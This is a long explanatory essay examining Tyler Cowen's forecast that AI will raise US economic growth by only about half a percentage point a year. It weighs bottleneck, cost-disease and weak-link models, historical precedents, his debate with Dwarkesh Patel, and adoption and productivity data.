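# Tyler Cowen's case that AI will raise economic growth by only about half a percentage point a year

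## What Cowen predicts and what half a percentage point means

Tyler Cowen, an American economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, has argued since 2023 that AI will raise US economic growth by only about half a percentage point a year. Many people who build AI expect it to multiply growth several times over. Cowen shares their high opinion of the technology. He uses it to answer questions while he reads history and to find places to eat when he travels. He has also moved about two-thirds of his working effort out of writing because he thinks he cannot compete with machines at it for much longer.

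Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises from one year to the next, after adjusting for inflation. An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Economists usually use "productivity" to mean output per hour, which is the part of growth that AI would mainly affect. A percentage point measures a change in a rate. If growth goes from 2% to 2.5%, it has risen by half a percentage point, and the economy is growing a quarter faster than before. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention to ordinary productive use across the economy, which can take decades.

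Explosive growth means growth in an advanced economy far above anything on record. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen's most persistent questioner on the subject, described it to him as 20% a year or more. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Others use different thresholds. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions by AI insiders that range from growth of 10–15% a year to the economy doubling every year.

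### The forecast since 2023

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished in full, Cowen estimated that AI would add one-quarter to one-half of a percentage point to annual US growth. He stressed that this was a guess. He was answering analysts who thought AI might raise US growth to 30% a year.

Patel interviewed Cowen at the Progress Conference in October 2024 and released the conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025. Much of it was about why AI would not bring explosive growth. Cowen then wrote up his side of the argument in a blog post of 3 February 2025, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. His central estimate was now half a percentage point, which had been the top of his earlier range, though it was still "very much a guess".

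Cowen's forecast has barely changed since then. In a keynote at a summit held by the AI company Sana in New York on 21 May 2026, he forecast growth of 2.5% instead of 2%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). He repeated the figure on the company's podcast, in the 2026 episode *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. In July, a host of the technology talk show TBPN suggested he deserved a victory lap. Cowen said he was seeing "a lot of confirmation", because people kept telling him they would have expected a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 to change the world, and it had not. He expected AI to add half a percentage point to growth over time "and maybe a bit more", according to the transcript of TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026).

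Cowen supports his half-point estimate with a historical comparison rather than a model. He doubts that the standard growth models can give reliable answers, because AI partly resembles extra labour, extra capital and a general gain in efficiency, but doesn't quite match any of them. In both of the 2026 interviews he pointed to 1995–1998, when, by his account, better software and inventory management raised US growth or productivity by about half a point. He told Sana's founder Joel Hellermark that AI is far better than that software, but that its quality "is not the bottleneck" because the gain is limited by how fast people and institutions adopt it.

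That reasoning shows that half a point is possible but not that it is likely, and the benchmark it uses is imprecise. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) estimates that the spread of broadband internet in the late 1990s raised US growth by about one percentage point. Applying Cowen's reasoning to that estimate would double his forecast.

### What the half point adds up to

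The 2023 column gives a worked example using US income per person, which was then approaching $80,000. After 50 years, it would be about $215,000 with 2% annual growth (80,000 × 1.02⁵⁰) and about $275,000 with 2.5% (80,000 × 1.025⁵⁰). The extra half point would make the average American about 28% richer. An extra quarter point, the bottom of Cowen's original range, would bring income to about $243,000.

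Most of that gain comes late. The faster economy is only 5% ahead of the slower one after ten years, and 16% ahead after thirty. This is why Cowen expects people who don't follow the subject closely to notice little from one year to the next. For comparison, 50 years of growth at 10% a year would turn the same $80,000 into more than $9 million.

The example also depends on the boost lasting for the whole 50 years. The gain Cowen uses as his yardstick lasted about three years, and an extra half point for three years makes an economy only 1.5% larger. His column cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to a world economy of about $100 trillion, which he calls "noticeable but not spectacular". That estimate is for a one-off rise in the level of output, and nine years of the extra half point would add about as much, so it doesn't by itself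 support a forecast of faster growth for 50 years. Cowen's examples assume an extra half point for half a century, which is a very different claim about AI from half a point for a decade.

### Whether it would rescue the public finances

Cowen thinks this small increase would have a large effect on US public finances. In the New York keynote he said that with growth of 2.5% the national debt, now $39 trillion, "converges to a manageable level" instead of exploding. On the podcast he said that the extra half point was enough to fix the country's deficit problem. Sana's description of the keynote, which New Savanna reproduced in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

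The idea that growth can shrink a debt burden is orthodox. The economist Greg Mankiw, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, listed faster growth alongside higher taxes and spending cuts as a way out in EconoFact's *EFChats Transcript On Debt Fiscal Crises and AI* (2025). What matters is the size of the debt relative to GDP, and a short equation governs how it changes:

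d(next year) = d × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of the economy. The primary deficit, p, is government spending excluding interest, minus tax revenue, as a share of GDP. Interest increases the debt and economic growth increases GDP, so the path of the debt ratio depends heavily on the gap between the two rates, r − g. The economist Paul Krugman called this gap "an important point" in a conversation about the debt with Jared Bernstein.

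If growth exceeds the interest rate and the primary deficit stays constant, the ratio climbs towards a ceiling of p × (1 + g) / (g − r). If the interest rate equals or exceeds growth, any lasting primary deficit makes the ratio rise without limit. The table applies this to a hypothetical but plausible country that starts with debt of 100% of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2% of GDP every year. Interest and growth are both adjusted for inflation.

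| Interest rate | Debt after 30 years, growth 2% | Debt after 30 years, growth 2.5% | Ceiling, growth 2% | Ceiling, growth 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 127% | 113% | 204% | 137% |
| 2% | 160% | 142% | none | 410% |
| 3% | 203% | 180% | none | none |

In every row, the extra half point of growth lowers the debt ratio, by roughly 14 to 23 points of GDP over thirty years. Whether it makes the ratio level off depends on the interest rate. At 1%, the ratio would level off even without AI, though at a much higher level. At 2%, the ratio would rise endlessly without the boost and levels off with it, as Cowen says, but at four times GDP, which few people would call manageable. At 3%, the ratio keeps rising with or without the boost.

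Growth of 2.5% can do what Cowen claims if Congress does not spend the extra revenue. Suppose, in the middle row, that taxes take 18% of GDP and that spending starts at 20% of GDP and keeps growing at the old rate of 2% a year while the economy grows at 2.5%. The primary deficit then closes by itself in a little over twenty years. Debt peaks at about 111% of GDP after some fifteen years and then falls.

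There are reasons to doubt that the US government would restrain its spending. Cowen expects AI to lengthen lives, and thinks that what is now called health care could reach 30% to 40% of GDP. The government pays for much of health care and most old-age pensions, so longer lives would push its spending up. Interest rates may also rise, because faster growth tends to increase demand for borrowing, and any such rise would cancel part of the gain from growth.

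The resulting growth rate also depends on the baseline. Cowen adds his half point to 2%, which is the growth of income per person in his compounding example but the growth of the whole economy in his debt argument. Growth of the whole economy also depends on how many people work, and a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* pointed out that the American labour force is going to shrink. The survey paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the typical baseline of government and private forecasters as 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Adding half a point to 1.7% gives 2.2%, which is only 0.2 points above the 2% Cowen starts from.

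### What Cowen does not claim

Cowen predicts this small increase even though he thinks highly of the technology. He wrote in February 2025 that his optimism about the models themselves was a weighted average of what he heard from people in the field. Around the same time, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI was already doing well over half the work in some areas, such as programming. By 2026 he was predicting that medicine would "basically cure everything that kills people" over something like 40 years. He has also written that nothing else on the horizon is likely to raise growth more than AI.

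Cowen still expects daily life to change. He thinks most jobs will change, without mass unemployment, and he told Hellermark that people looking back in 30 years will feel that they have lived in two different worlds. His growth estimate alone doesn't explain such a large change, because an extra half point a year would leave people only 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been, and 22% richer after 40.

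Cowen argues that GDP misses much of what a radical technology does. A new cure for pancreatic cancer would in effect lower the price of a cure from infinity to a finite sum, and no one knows how to count that in a growth rate. If an office worker uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours, and spends the time saved at leisure, the gain doesn't appear in the statistics. The half-point forecast is therefore about measured growth. It can be tested, but it could prove correct even if people thought AI had changed everything.

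Asked what would move him to an estimate of two points or more, Cowen said he would update "immediately" if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work. He sees "no logical barrier" to that but thinks it very unlikely, because he reckons that 40% to 50% of the US economy, including government, higher education, nonprofits and much of health care, is very slow to adjust.

### Three claims in one

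Cowen usually presents three claims as a single argument: that AI will spread slowly, that explosive growth is unlikely, and that AI will raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

Slow diffusion alone does not imply a small increase in growth. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and that this takes 40 years, the time Cowen allows for electricity. Annual growth would then be about 1.8 points higher throughout, more than three times his figure. A half-point increase also requires the total measured gain over those 40 years to be only about 22%, and the pace of adoption does not determine the size of that gain.

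The case against explosive growth is also compatible with a much larger boost than Cowen predicts. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, for reasons that overlap with Cowen's, yet their own baseline is 4% to 5%. Compared with 2% growth, that is a boost of 2 to 3 percentage points, four to six times as large as his. Anthropic's economic scenarios, as summarised by the Bennett School of Public Policy, are a "modest" 2.4% a year, a "substantial" 5.4% and an "extreme" 15.4%. Cowen's 2.5% is close to the lowest, and ruling out 15.4% doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer his figure to 5.4%.

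## The theoretical argument: slow sectors, scarce inputs and weak links

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that a string quartet needed as many players and as much time to perform Beethoven as it had in Beethoven's day. Factory workers, meanwhile, produced more and earned more every year. Orchestras and theatres had to raise pay too or lose people to better-paid jobs, so tickets became more expensive even though performers were no more productive. This effect, called cost disease, makes sectors with slow productivity growth more expensive and increases their share of spending. Cowen puts it first among his reasons for expecting only a modest boost from AI.

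### Slow sectors

In Cowen's version, lightly regulated firms adopt AI quickly, produce far more and cut their prices. Government offices, universities and hospitals adopt it slowly, so their services become relatively more expensive and make up a larger share of the economy. This effect grows stronger as AI improves. Cowen once suggested that an AI developer sit in on a faculty senate meeting to be convinced.

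Cowen told Patel that the slow sectors add up to half the economy. He counted roughly 18% of GDP for government consumption, almost 20% for health care, 6–7% for education, and an unknown amount for nonprofits. But these categories overlap. Public schools belong to both education and government, veterans' hospitals belong to both health care and government, and many of the largest American nonprofits are hospitals and universities. Without the double counting, the total is probably nearer 40%.

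The slow sector's exact share of the economy doesn't matter much. Suppose the economy consists of two equal halves and the slow half grows at 2% a year. The other half then has to grow at 3% for the whole economy to grow at 2.5%, and at 38% for the whole to grow at 20%. If the slow part is only 40% of the economy, the required rates are 2.8% and 32%.

So slow sectors are a good reason to doubt 20% growth but a poor reason to expect only 2.5%. Cowen told Patel that adoption will happen "very quickly" in the less regulated sectors, yet his forecast implies that growth in those sectors will rise by only one percentage point. If the fast half of the economy grew at 6%, which is still far from explosive, and the slow half grew at 2%, the whole economy would grow at 4%.

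Cost disease then changes the weights. Statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, and when a product becomes very cheap its share usually shrinks, because people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Suppose the fast sector's share falls from a half to a third. If that sector grows by 38% and the slow one by 2%, the whole economy now grows by only 14%. In the simple model below, the share falls that far once the fast sector's output has doubled relative to the slow sector's. This takes a little over two years if the sectors grow at 38% and 2% a year, but about seventy if they grow at 3% and 2%. Cost disease would therefore slow explosive growth quickly but would hardly affect a modest boost, whether half a point or somewhat more.

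### Scarce inputs

Cowen sees cost disease as one case of a wider principle. He asked Patel to imagine five inputs to production, one of which is intelligence. If intelligence becomes abundant, the other four constrain output more, and additional intelligence is worth less. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he lists energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity as possible constraints.

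Cowen's main example is medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs no faster than before, approval limits how quickly new drugs reach patients. There would still be some gain, because companies could put the best of ten candidates into trials instead of the only one they had. Energy is another bottleneck, because new nuclear plants may take ten years or more. When Patel asked him to be specific, Cowen pointed at the conference audience and said "Humans". He expects people who raised their children for one kind of world to resist when AI starts to build another, and he does not predict how that fight will end.

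A small model shows how far this reasoning goes. Let A be everything AI can supply and B everything else, and let output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

With A and B both at 1, output is 1. If B stays at 1, doubling A raises output by a third, to 1.33. Increasing A tenfold raises output to 1.82, and output approaches 2 as A grows without limit. However good AI becomes, it can at most double output in this example, which is Cowen's argument in its simplest form.

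But doubling output is far more than Cowen forecasts. His extra half point a year adds 16% over thirty years, and in this model an increase in A of less than 40% is enough to produce that. Something other than the bottleneck has to explain why so little of the possible gain arrives.

### Humans as the weakest part

The O-ring model is a more extreme version of the same argument. The economist Michael Kremer developed it in 1993, partly inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, 2026). Cowen compares it to basketball, where opponents will keep shooting over a team's worst defender, however good the other four are. He expects humans to be the weak link wherever people and AI work together. For example, someone who can't tell a good answer from an excellent one gains little from a better model.

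Cowen's version is harsher than Kremer's, in which the quality of every step multiplies together. Suppose a product takes ten steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time. The product comes out right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, that rises to 90%, and the factory makes more than two and a half times as many good products, even though the person doing the tenth step is no better than before. In Cowen's version, where the worst performer alone sets the quality of the product, as in the basketball example, nine perfect steps would add nothing. In either version, improving those nine steps further would bring no gain.

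Cowen's last argument is that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. He bases this on labour market data, which he reads as showing that a higher IQ raises wages only slightly. The link between IQ and pay is weak evidence for this, though. Wages measure what people earn from their own intelligence, and a chemist who invents a better battery collects only a small part of what it is worth to everyone else. The data also compare one human with another, so they are of little use in predicting the effect of running a million copies of an excellent engineer. Cowen anticipates some of this and replies that people would still hold back a superintelligent machine, except in specialised calculations where it doesn't have to work with them.

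### The case for explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth think machines will do most work without human partners. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu made their case in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can build a second copy of every workplace and double its output. But some of the extra workers do research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles.

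Human reproduction used to limit this loop, since populations grow by a few per cent a year at most. AI workers run on chips, so higher output pays for the chips to run more workers, including researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

Clancy answered with a model of research developed by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, an invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers retrain to help with the rest, the pace of invention doubles, but only once. For growth to keep accelerating, automation has to speed up or reach every task.

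Besiroglu thought even partial automation would be enough for a long boom. With 75% of tasks automated, he reckoned that ten times as many digital workers would do as much as doubling all human inputs, and he expected their number to grow at least tenfold. The small model above gives a larger gain. With a weight of 0.75 on A, ten times as much A triples output, although the ceiling is then four. He also expected investors to target the bottlenecks, for example by launching dozens of experimental rockets at once instead of one a year.

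Clancy doubted that so many workarounds would all succeed. He listed obstacles such as crops that need time to grow, professional licences, planning permission and customers who want to deal with a human, and called them "a billion little bottlenecks". He put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% if AI could do most or all human work, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy still expected growth to pick up, so his view is closer to Cowen's on explosive growth than on the half-point estimate.

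Later models haven't settled this. Besiroglu's review with Ege Erdil, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds that growth comes later when tasks depend more strongly on one another. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth explodes even with strongly dependent tasks, because data improves the machines, helps automate new tasks and never wears out. Such models often leave out what Cowen cares about. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, for example, includes some bottlenecks but not the rules that could reserve jobs such as court judge for people.

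### Patel's objections and Cowen's replies

Patel began with cost disease, in which barbers become expensive because workers are scarce and richer industries bid up their pay. He asked why wages in barbershops and restaurants would rise if AI could give each of them a thousand times the workers. Cowen replied with the five inputs, arguing that the scarcity moves to another input. Patel is right that Baumol's original mechanism needs scarce human labour. But cutting hair is physical work, so his example depends on capable robots as well as software, and even with robots a barbershop needs premises and customers.

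Patel said that if one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them and must choose between putting them in finance, technology or chip-making. He asked whether bottlenecks could really cancel out the benefit of having a thousand times as many. Cowen said that successful people score nine out of ten on eight or nine traits at once, and that IQ is only one of them. Patel answered that AI would also be diligent and patient, and would write the best report the FDA had ever seen. Cowen agreed that AI would be smart and conscientious, but kept his estimate of half a percentage point a year because clinical trials and regulation would remain.

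He also pointed to clean water. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply, and no shortage of intelligence explains it.

Both men were speaking at a conference on progress studies, a movement that hopes to speed up growth by improving institutions. Patel saw a contradiction in expecting reform of a research funder like the National Institutes of Health to raise growth noticeably when ten billion extra brilliant people would barely do so. Cowen replied that most inputs have diminishing returns, and the small model supports him. If A starts at 10 and B at 1, doubling A adds 5% to output, while doubling B adds 83%. Cowen can therefore consistently expect little from more intelligence and a great deal from better institutions. The same numbers also help Patel's case, however, because AI that made institutions even slightly better would raise output substantially.

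Cowen's argument about population was weaker. He cited the Stanford economist Charles Jones as an expert who did not predict very rapid growth, and asked who he was to disagree. Patel pointed out that population is the main input in Jones's model, and that a large enough increase in it produces explosive growth. Cowen said he didn't agree with the model, which he called too much of a "one-factor" one. He can still cite Jones's judgement as support, but not the model. Cowen thought the harm from a shrinking population was greater than the benefit from a growing one. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, though he accepted that a population a tenth the size could not sustain today's economy.

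The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long response to the interview, thought the half-point forecast made sense only if AI stopped improving much beyond its current level. Cowen denies assuming that, and everything he says about the technology supports that denial. Mowshowitz has a stronger argument that some of Cowen's own expectations imply more growth than Cowen forecasts. For instance, if energy is the limit, AI must have expanded the economy a good deal by the time it runs out of power.

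Mowshowitz also accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. This overstates Cowen's view, since diminishing returns still leave some use for extra intelligence. But Cowen does treat B, the things AI can't supply, as nearly fixed. In the small model, once A is plentiful the economy grows about as fast as B does. If AI helped to build power stations, run trials and make robots, and this made B grow at 5% a year, the economy's growth would approach 5% even though B was still the bottleneck.

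### Jones's weak-link models

Charles Jones has done the most to quantify this dispute. In a weak-link model, tasks complement one another, so those not yet automated limit total output. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but that we are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but only after machines have automated the vast majority of the weak links. In mid-2026 he went on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

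Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula that generalises the small model. If AI performs tasks worth a share s of GDP without limit, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, no substitution is possible, and when it reaches one, no task is essential and the gain becomes infinite. The small model has s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The table applies the formula to a third and to half of the economy, and adds each gain, spread over thirty years, to 2% growth.

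| Elasticity σ | Total gain, AI does a third | Extra growth a year | Total gain, AI does half | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.3 points | 19% | 0.6 points |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.6 points | 35% | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.4 points | 100% | 2.4 points |
| 0.75 | 238% | 4.2 points | 700% | 7.3 points |

The range of possible results includes Cowen's half point, if the elasticity is low, and numbers more than ten times as large. Nobody knows the elasticity with much confidence. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper used 0.5, the March 2026 version used 0.3, and by July a critic of the paper was quoting 0.2.

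In Jones and Tonetti's full model, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so over time they take over more tasks, including research, which produces ideas that improve the machines further. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

In the slow run, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075, so it reaches Cowen's rate about fifty years later than he forecasts. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. The early version that Cowen presented in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gain at 19%. An extra half point of growth a year from now until 2060 would raise incomes by about 18%. No other theoretical result comes as close to his forecast, though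 he doesn't derive his number from it.

In the fast run, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, or 13% in Jones's slides from May 2026. Growth in this run starts at 4.2%, about double the US trend, so the dates hold only if the change has already happened.

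Both runs have the same weak links and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The historical estimate of that speed is fragile. Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their figure, their estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

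Critics think the slow run misses what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers and no way for AI to speed up AI research specifically. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts the framework but expects general-purpose robots around 2030. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and calming a dementia patient at night as examples of tasks that people will probably still do for decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to beat people at any of those tasks that growth depends on, so that the remaining limits are things like energy, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

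## The record of adoption: past technologies and AI so far

Growth models can produce almost any number, so Cowen relies more on history. In his 2023 column, excerpted on Marginal Revolution, he noted that British growth was only about 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, the supposed take-off of the Industrial Revolution. Growth averaged about 2.4% in the strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. Each advance depended on others being in place first. A steel mill might need a railway nearby, and railway companies first had to agree on a gauge.

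These figures are good evidence against a sudden jump. Britain's Industrial Revolution, perhaps the most important economic change in history, took some eighty years to raise growth by 1.8 percentage points. But 1.8 points is more than three times what Cowen expects from AI. Adding it to today's 2% growth would give 3.8%, and quadrupling today's rate, as Britain quadrupled its own, would give 8%.

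Cowen told Hellermark that AI isn't quite another Industrial Revolution and that electricity may be the best comparison. Electricity took about 40 years to transform the economy, largely because factories had to reorganize to make good use of it. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shaft, and gained little. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first New York power station, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove US factory machinery.

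Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that. Hellermark thought it already had, reaching perhaps half of all knowledge workers within two or three years, and asked why growth hadn't risen. Cowen answered that the old statistics are poor, and that as best anyone can tell, the US often grew at less than 1% a year during electrification. That is hard to reconcile with Jones, who says US income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years.

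The steady 2% growth rate is a problem for people who expect an explosion, because electricity, cars, computers and the internet did not lift growth far above it for long. It is also a slight problem for Cowen, because each new technology may mostly replace the fading contribution of older ones. AI could then add half a point a year compared with a world without it, while measured growth stayed at 2% instead of rising to 2.5%.

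Cowen's other long-run example, which he credits to the economist Garett Jones, is Asia. The development of Korea, China and India brought a huge number of potential researchers and inventors into the world economy, yet US growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently. Cowen treats this as a precedent for AI, but it is a weak one. Nobody knows how fast the US would have grown without those people, and if new ideas are becoming harder to find, the added researchers may have prevented a larger slowdown. Many of them also spent their working lives helping their own countries catch up, and those countries grew very fast.

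### The late-1990s boom

Cowen's number is closest to the evidence for the late 1990s, when he says better software and inventory management added half a point. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, tested the role of computers in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) using growth accounting, which splits productivity growth into the contribution of extra equipment per worker and total factor productivity, the part that extra labour and capital don't explain.

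Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. Oliner and Sichel attributed a little under half a point of that to businesses using more computers, software and communications equipment, and roughly another quarter point to advances in making computers and chips. Cowen's figure is therefore about right for the gain from *using* the technology. The Bennett School of Public Policy's figure of one point matches the entire speed-up, including the third that computers don't explain.

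The precedent supports a boost of half to three-quarters of a point, but not one that lasts fifty years. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, and Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, describes the earlier boom as a temporary break in a stagnation that began in the 1970s. The precedent also doesn't set an upper limit, since Cowen thinks AI is far better than the software of 1995.

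### Patel's counterexamples

Patel drew the opposite conclusion from history. He asked Cowen to imagine telling a farmer in 2000 BC that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster, and the farmer objecting that bottlenecks would prevent it. Cowen said he would tell the farmer it would take a long time, and the farmer would agree. When Patel asked whether growth could at least accelerate without bottlenecks cancelling the gain, Cowen said he didn't know what "could" meant and turned to market prices.

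Cowen's reply succeeds as a point about timing. By his account, sustained growth began in England in the 1620s at about 1% a year, two centuries before the boom of 1831–73. But he did not answer Patel's question, which was whether bottlenecks keep growth near the rate people are used to. The farmer's bottlenecks were real, but growth still eventually rose many times over.

Patel then raised China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen first talked about China's present troubles, which didn't answer the point. When Patel pressed him, he said China had started from an income of around $200 a head. This is a much better answer, because a poor country can buy machines and copy methods that richer countries spent a century developing, while the US would have to invent most of what it adopts.

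Still, China's record counts against the broader claim that people and institutions always hold growth down to a few per cent. Chinese officials and companies built power stations, ports and whole cities at a pace that would have seemed impossible in the 1970s. If AI supplied the inventions, a rich country might only need to deploy them quickly, as China did. China's boom began with a change in institutions, of a kind Cowen thinks is unlikely in the US.

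Patel also argued that AIs can make more AIs, so growth can feed on itself. Cowen replied that the classical economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had understood this about human beings, who also multiply, and had seen that extra people bring diminishing returns when other inputs are scarce. Patel asked how they had been right, given that billions more people had produced many more ideas and industries. Cowen conceded that they had been too pessimistic, but he kept their logic. His historical example supports Patel's argument, because new ideas more than offset the diminishing returns.

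### How widely businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, puts the share that had at about 18% at the end of 2025. By December 2026 it was about a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If the overall share kept rising at that pace, half of US businesses would use AI by about 2030, a much faster spread than electricity's.

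Other surveys give higher numbers. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Part of the gap probably comes from company size. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that most American businesses are tiny and that larger ones adopt AI more often.

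Adopting AI does not mean using it heavily, however. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, found adoption "widespread but shallow". The productivity gains the executives perceived from AI were larger than the measured gains.

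People have been very quick to try AI tools, so Cowen's account of slow adoption fits these numbers only if adoption means reorganising work.

### Productivity so far

Federal Reserve staff reviewed the evidence in the summer of 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI's effects on productivity growth across the economy "appear to be small so far". US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually, so their review supports Cowen more on the present than on the long run.

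Imas reads the figures differently, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI.

Later figures haven't resolved the disagreement. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate that would be very high if it lasted, but quarterly figures vary widely. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so the increase in growth is close to the half point Cowen expects from AI, though the match is a coincidence if Carollo and colleagues are right about the causes.

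Soto and colleagues compared industries to look for AI's effect on productivity. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in less exposed ones such as construction. But this pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so AI may have little to do with it. A widening gap would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity.

Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. Rinehart (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate that such gains don't automatically reach the wider economy. If a programmer spends a quarter of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part, the programmer saves an eighth of the week. But if the new code waits for the same security review as before, the company may release its product no sooner.

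### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes spending on new buildings and equipment. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centres and computing equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026. The net contribution varied widely from quarter to quarter, because much of the equipment was imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and servers, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $70 million as imports, so GDP rises by $30 million.

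Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If spending on data centres, after subtracting imports, goes from 1% to 1.5% of GDP in a year, it adds half a point to that year's growth, but nothing the year after if it stays at 1.5%. US growth could therefore reach Cowen's 2.5% for a year or two through construction alone, which would be weak evidence about the effect he is predicting.

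The rapid growth in AI companies' sales is compatible with a modest forecast for economic growth. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is an increase of about $62 billion at an annual rate. Even if every dollar of it had come from American customers and counted as American output, it would be only about 0.2% of US GDP.

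Cowen says the revolution in programming "already has arrived". The US has roughly 1.7 million software developers, and their combined pay is less than 1% of GDP. If AI doubled each developer's output, the extra software, valued at their current pay, would be a one-time gain of less than 1% of GDP. A larger effect would have to come from other industries using the software, and Cowen calls the size of that effect an open question. In the 1990s, using computers added more to productivity growth than making them, so the small software workforce is not a reason to expect a small final effect.

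### Mathematics as a test

Hellermark also asked Cowen about the Millennium problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. Cowen expected AI to solve many of them. He doubted that this would do much for living standards until someone turned the results into products, which would then face regulation, testing and public distrust.

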